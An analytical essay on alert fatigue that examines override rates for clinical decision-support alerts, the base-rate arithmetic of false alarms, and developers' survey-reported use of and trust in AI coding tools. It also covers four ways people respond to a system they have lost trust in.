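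In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) analysed a year of allergy alerts at a hospital in Alabama. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers.

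| Type of alert | Number of alerts | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergies, Alabama | 101,492 | 98.9% |
| All interrupting alerts, same hospital | Not reported | 81.3% |
| High blood pressure | 1,243 | 59.6% |
| Genes and painkillers | 2,361 | 37.4% |

Clinicians had good reasons to dismiss the allergy alerts. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned a related drug. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52%, they had received it after the hospital recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest the software could suppress many of these alerts.

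Clinicians overrode 98.9% of the alerts for drugs that patients had already taken and 98.8% of the others. If they had judged each alert on its merits, though, the first rate should have been clearly higher. They also overrode 98.5% of alerts when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers that they often expect such alerts and click on a meaningless reason. Masud and colleagues consider habit a possible explanation for the override rate, and the similar rates across alerts support it.

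Clinicians responded very differently to the painkiller alerts. They overrode 60% of them when the patient had taken a drug of this type before, but only about 4% (37 of 949) when the patient had not. Override rates ranged from 4% in emergency departments to 57% in rheumatology. Clinicians may have paid more attention to these alerts, or those who treat long-term pain may have been reluctant to change a prescription that was working. Either way, their response depended on the patient, so they were not dismissing every alert out of habit.

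### Why most alerts can be false when the detector is accurate

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients for a condition that 1% of them have. Its detector catches 95% of the patients with the condition and correctly stays silent for 95% of those without it. It will raise 95 true alerts among the 100 sick patients and 495 false ones among the 9,900 others. Only 95 of the 590 alerts, or 16%, are true, because the healthy patients so greatly outnumber the sick ones. In general,

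share of alerts that are true = (*s* × *r*) / [*s* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *r*)],

where *r* is the share of patients with the condition, *s* is the share of sick patients the detector catches (its sensitivity), and *c* is the share of healthy patients it leaves alone (its specificity). Improving the detector's sensitivity to 100% would raise the share of true alerts only to about 17%. Improving its specificity to 99% would raise it to 49%.

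Real systems produce similar figures. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of 31,951 hospital stays (3.3%). The model caught 62% of these cases and wrongly flagged 12.4% of the stays without sepsis (a specificity of 87.6%). That makes about 650 true alerts and 3,830 false ones, so about one alert in seven was true.

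That calculation counts each stay once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed each prediction separately, only 4% of alerts were true. They also simulated a common remedy, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one. The model was then barely better than chance at distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not (an AUC of 0.53). The researchers think this happened because early false alerts muted later true ones.

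### How false alarms weaken the response to true ones

A clinician who ignores every alert from a system like this is right 24 times out of 25. She sees nothing go wrong after nearly every alert she dismisses, which encourages her to keep dismissing them. Researchers call this the cry wolf effect. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces it to alarm thresholds that designers set very low to miss as few dangers as possible, and notes that people may respond more slowly as well as less often.

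The effect doesn't appear in every experiment. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that participants ignored the warning sounds whether or not they were fairly reliable, and cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different rates of false alarms. One reason may be that a driver can look at the road and see whether the hazard is there, whereas a nurse in another room has to stop what she is doing to check an alarm.

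Evidence from hospitals is consistent with the effect but relies heavily on what staff report. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than ten. But wards with more alerts probably also have sicker patients and busier nurses, either of which could also reduce vigilance and increase overrides.

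Alerts that are mostly false can still be worth answering when they warn of something as dangerous as sepsis. If checking an alert takes five minutes and one in 25 is true, staff spend about two hours for each true alert. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of a different sepsis system in five hospitals, where mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours. If prompt confirmation caused that difference and had the same effect here, about 30 true alerts, or 63 hours of checking, would prevent one death. The real number of hours is probably higher, because nobody randomised how quickly clinicians responded, and they would have recognised some of these patients without an alert.

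### When an override is under-reliance

Overriding an alert is under-reliance only if the alert was correct and useful for that patient. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025), two pharmacists at a university hospital in Erlangen, Germany, checked each of 647 medication alerts, most of which the software had classified as severe. They judged 535 to be correct, but only 105 relevant to the patient. For example, an alert may correctly warn that two drugs together can raise potassium to a dangerous level, but the warning is of little use if the patient's potassium is normal.

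Here is how three invented physicians might respond to those 647 alerts:

| Physician | Alerts overridden | Override rate | Relevant alerts overridden (of 105) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides everything | 647 | 100% | 105 |
| Overrides only the irrelevant ones | 542 | 84% | 0 |
| Overrides 542 at random | 542 | 84% | 88 on average |

An override rate of 84% is therefore possible whether clinicians judge every alert correctly or use no judgment at all. Some alerts also appear at the wrong moment because of faulty rules. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists one that prompts staff to verify a newly admitted patient's medication, but also interrupts outpatient clinicians who open the record.

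An override can mean that the clinician heeded the warning. In Alabama, the most common reason was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", at 42.8%. For the blood pressure alert, clinicians chose options to repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss it with the patient in 650 of 742 overrides (88%). These may be sensible responses to a single high reading, but they may also be the quickest buttons to press. Researchers could find out by checking whether a second measurement followed.

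The Erlangen physicians accepted 92% of the 244 recommendations pharmacists made, so they were not generally resistant to advice about drugs. The pharmacists had filtered out irrelevant warnings and could explain the rest in person, and the comparison doesn't show how much each advantage mattered. Almost two-thirds of their recommendations were not prompted by the software's alerts. A physician who assumed that no alert meant no problem would therefore have made omission errors, however well she handled the alerts.

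### Developers' trust and use, year by year

Many software developers can choose whether to use AI, unlike clinicians, who can't easily stop using their hospital's software. Stack Overflow's annual surveys track developers' use of AI and their trust in it. The figures through 2025 come from Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), its retrospective *A look back before we look forward* (2026) and The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* (2025). The 2026 figures come from Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which had 30,903 responses.

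| Year | Use AI tools | View AI tools favourably | Trust their accuracy | Distrust their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 77% | Similar to 2024 | Similar to 2024 |
| 2024 | 62% | 72% | 43% | 30% |
| 2025 | 79% | 60% | 33% | 46% |
| 2026 | Not comparable | 62% | New question | New question |

Between 2024 and 2025, use rose by 17 percentage points and trust fell by ten. It isn't clear what happened to trust after that. Stack Overflow reports that it rose from 31% to more than 87% in 2026, but this compares two different questions. Earlier surveys asked how much people trusted the accuracy of AI output. In 2026, people chose among statements about when they trust it, and the 87% includes everyone who trusts it for anything:

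| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Someone who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could easily choose the top answer in 2026 without having changed her mind. Answers to the favourability question are easier to compare, and favourability rose by only two points.

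Even the fall in 2025 may be smaller than it looks. In 2024, 37,302 people answered the trust question, close to the 37,600 or so who said they used AI tools, so Stack Overflow probably asked only users. If non-users also answered in 2025, they would have lowered average trust. In the extreme case where all of them distrusted AI, 42% of users would have trusted it and 32% would have distrusted it, nearly the same as in 2024.

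The respondents also changed from year to year. Our World in Data warns that the developers who respond choose to take part and are not a random sample, and Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Over 65,000 people responded in 2024, but fewer than half as many did in 2026. Developers who now put their questions to a chatbot may no longer visit the site, which would increase the share of sceptics among those who still do.

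### Why developers use tools they distrust

Employers may require staff to use AI even if the staff don't trust it. People learning to code provide a rough test of this explanation, because most have no employer. Their use also rose, from 63% in 2024 to 73% in 2025, while their trust fell from 49% to 37%, so pressure from employers can't be the whole explanation. It may still explain why use rose by 17 points among all respondents but only 10 among learners. Learners may also feel some pressure from the job market. A better test would be to ask developers whether their employer requires AI, then compare those who say yes with freelancers.

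Low checking costs explain how a sensible person can use a tool she distrusts. Suppose a developer needs an hour to write a function herself. Getting one from an AI and testing it takes ten minutes, and it is right 60% of the time. If she starts again by hand whenever it fails, her average time is

10 + 0.4 × 60 = 34 minutes.

Using the AI saves time if it is right more than one time in six. But if checking takes 45 minutes, the average time rises to 69 minutes and the developer should write the function herself. The most popular answer in 2026, trusting AI when its output is easy to verify, fits this reasoning well. However, Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that the top frustration, named by 45% of respondents, was AI solutions that are almost right. Such errors take longer to find, so some developers probably underestimate how long checking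 takes.

People can also use AI often but only for certain work. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), developers who work with AI mainly use it to generate code in familiar areas (67%) and to debug (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot systems that customers depend on. Using AI every day for familiar code is consistent with distrusting it on live systems.

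Selective use can explain why distrust and heavy use coexist, but it explains less well why they grew together. If growing distrust had led developers to avoid using AI for risky work, the share using it for that work should have fallen. In 2024, only 4.5% of users applied AI to deployment and monitoring. The 2026 question covered more activities, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that developers pulled back.

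### Four responses to lost trust

People who lose trust in a system can check its output more, use it for fewer tasks, ignore it, or use another tool instead. All four can reduce the rate at which they accept its output, but the consequences differ. Checking takes extra time but keeps most of the benefit, whereas people who ignore the system also miss its good advice.

| Response | What the system's log would show | What else would help to identify it |
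|---|---|---|
| Checking more | Longer pauses before accepting, more tests run, more sources opened | Records of checks made outside the system |
| Using it for fewer tasks | Requests of some kinds stop while others continue | Asking the same people each year which tasks they give it |
| Ignoring it | Advice still appears, but people dismiss it quickly whatever its content | An expert's judgment of which advice was right |
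| Working around it | Use falls, or work takes a route that the system doesn't monitor | Logs from the other tool, or a survey of what people use instead |

Developers report frequently checking AI output. Daws (2026), in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually*, describes AI agents as among the top tools for writing and testing code, though manual checks still determine what reaches customers. In the 2026 survey, 16% of respondents visited Stack Overflow more often to check the sources behind AI answers, a smaller share than the year before. A chatbot's log would record these visits only as a few minutes without typing.

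Researchers need to follow the same people over time to detect whether they stop using AI for particular tasks. The annual surveys sample a different group each time, so a lower figure for debugging could mean that users had stopped using AI for it or that new respondents had never tried it. A company with usage logs could classify each user's requests by task and check whether debugging requests stop after a bad answer while documentation requests continue.

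*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review, cites a study in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. In the Alabama log, the override rate hardly changed with the severity of the reaction or the patient's history, which is a more objective sign that people stop heeding alerts. Very short response times would strengthen the case, since nobody can assess a patient's allergies in one second.

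Workarounds are the easiest response to miss because they can make a log look better. Many hospital pumps have a library of safe doses and warn the nurse if she exceeds one, but she can avoid these warnings by programming the pump without the library. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* reports that hospitals with more alerts used the library slightly less (a correlation of −0.24). Nurses may have been avoiding the alerts, or a badly designed library may have caused both. If the most frustrated nurses stop using the library, the override rate can fall while the library protects fewer patients. Standing permissions in a coding agent can distort its approval rate in a similar way.

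People also do all of these things for reasons unrelated to trust. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of the locked cabinets from which nurses collect medicines, notes that nurses may bypass the normal procedure because of inconveniences such as queues. Similarly, a log of a developer switching to another chatbot looks the same whether the reason was a lower price or a bad answer. To attribute a change in behaviour to lost trust, researchers would have to measure trust before and after the change, and preferably randomise who sees the system fail, as Dietvorst and colleagues did.
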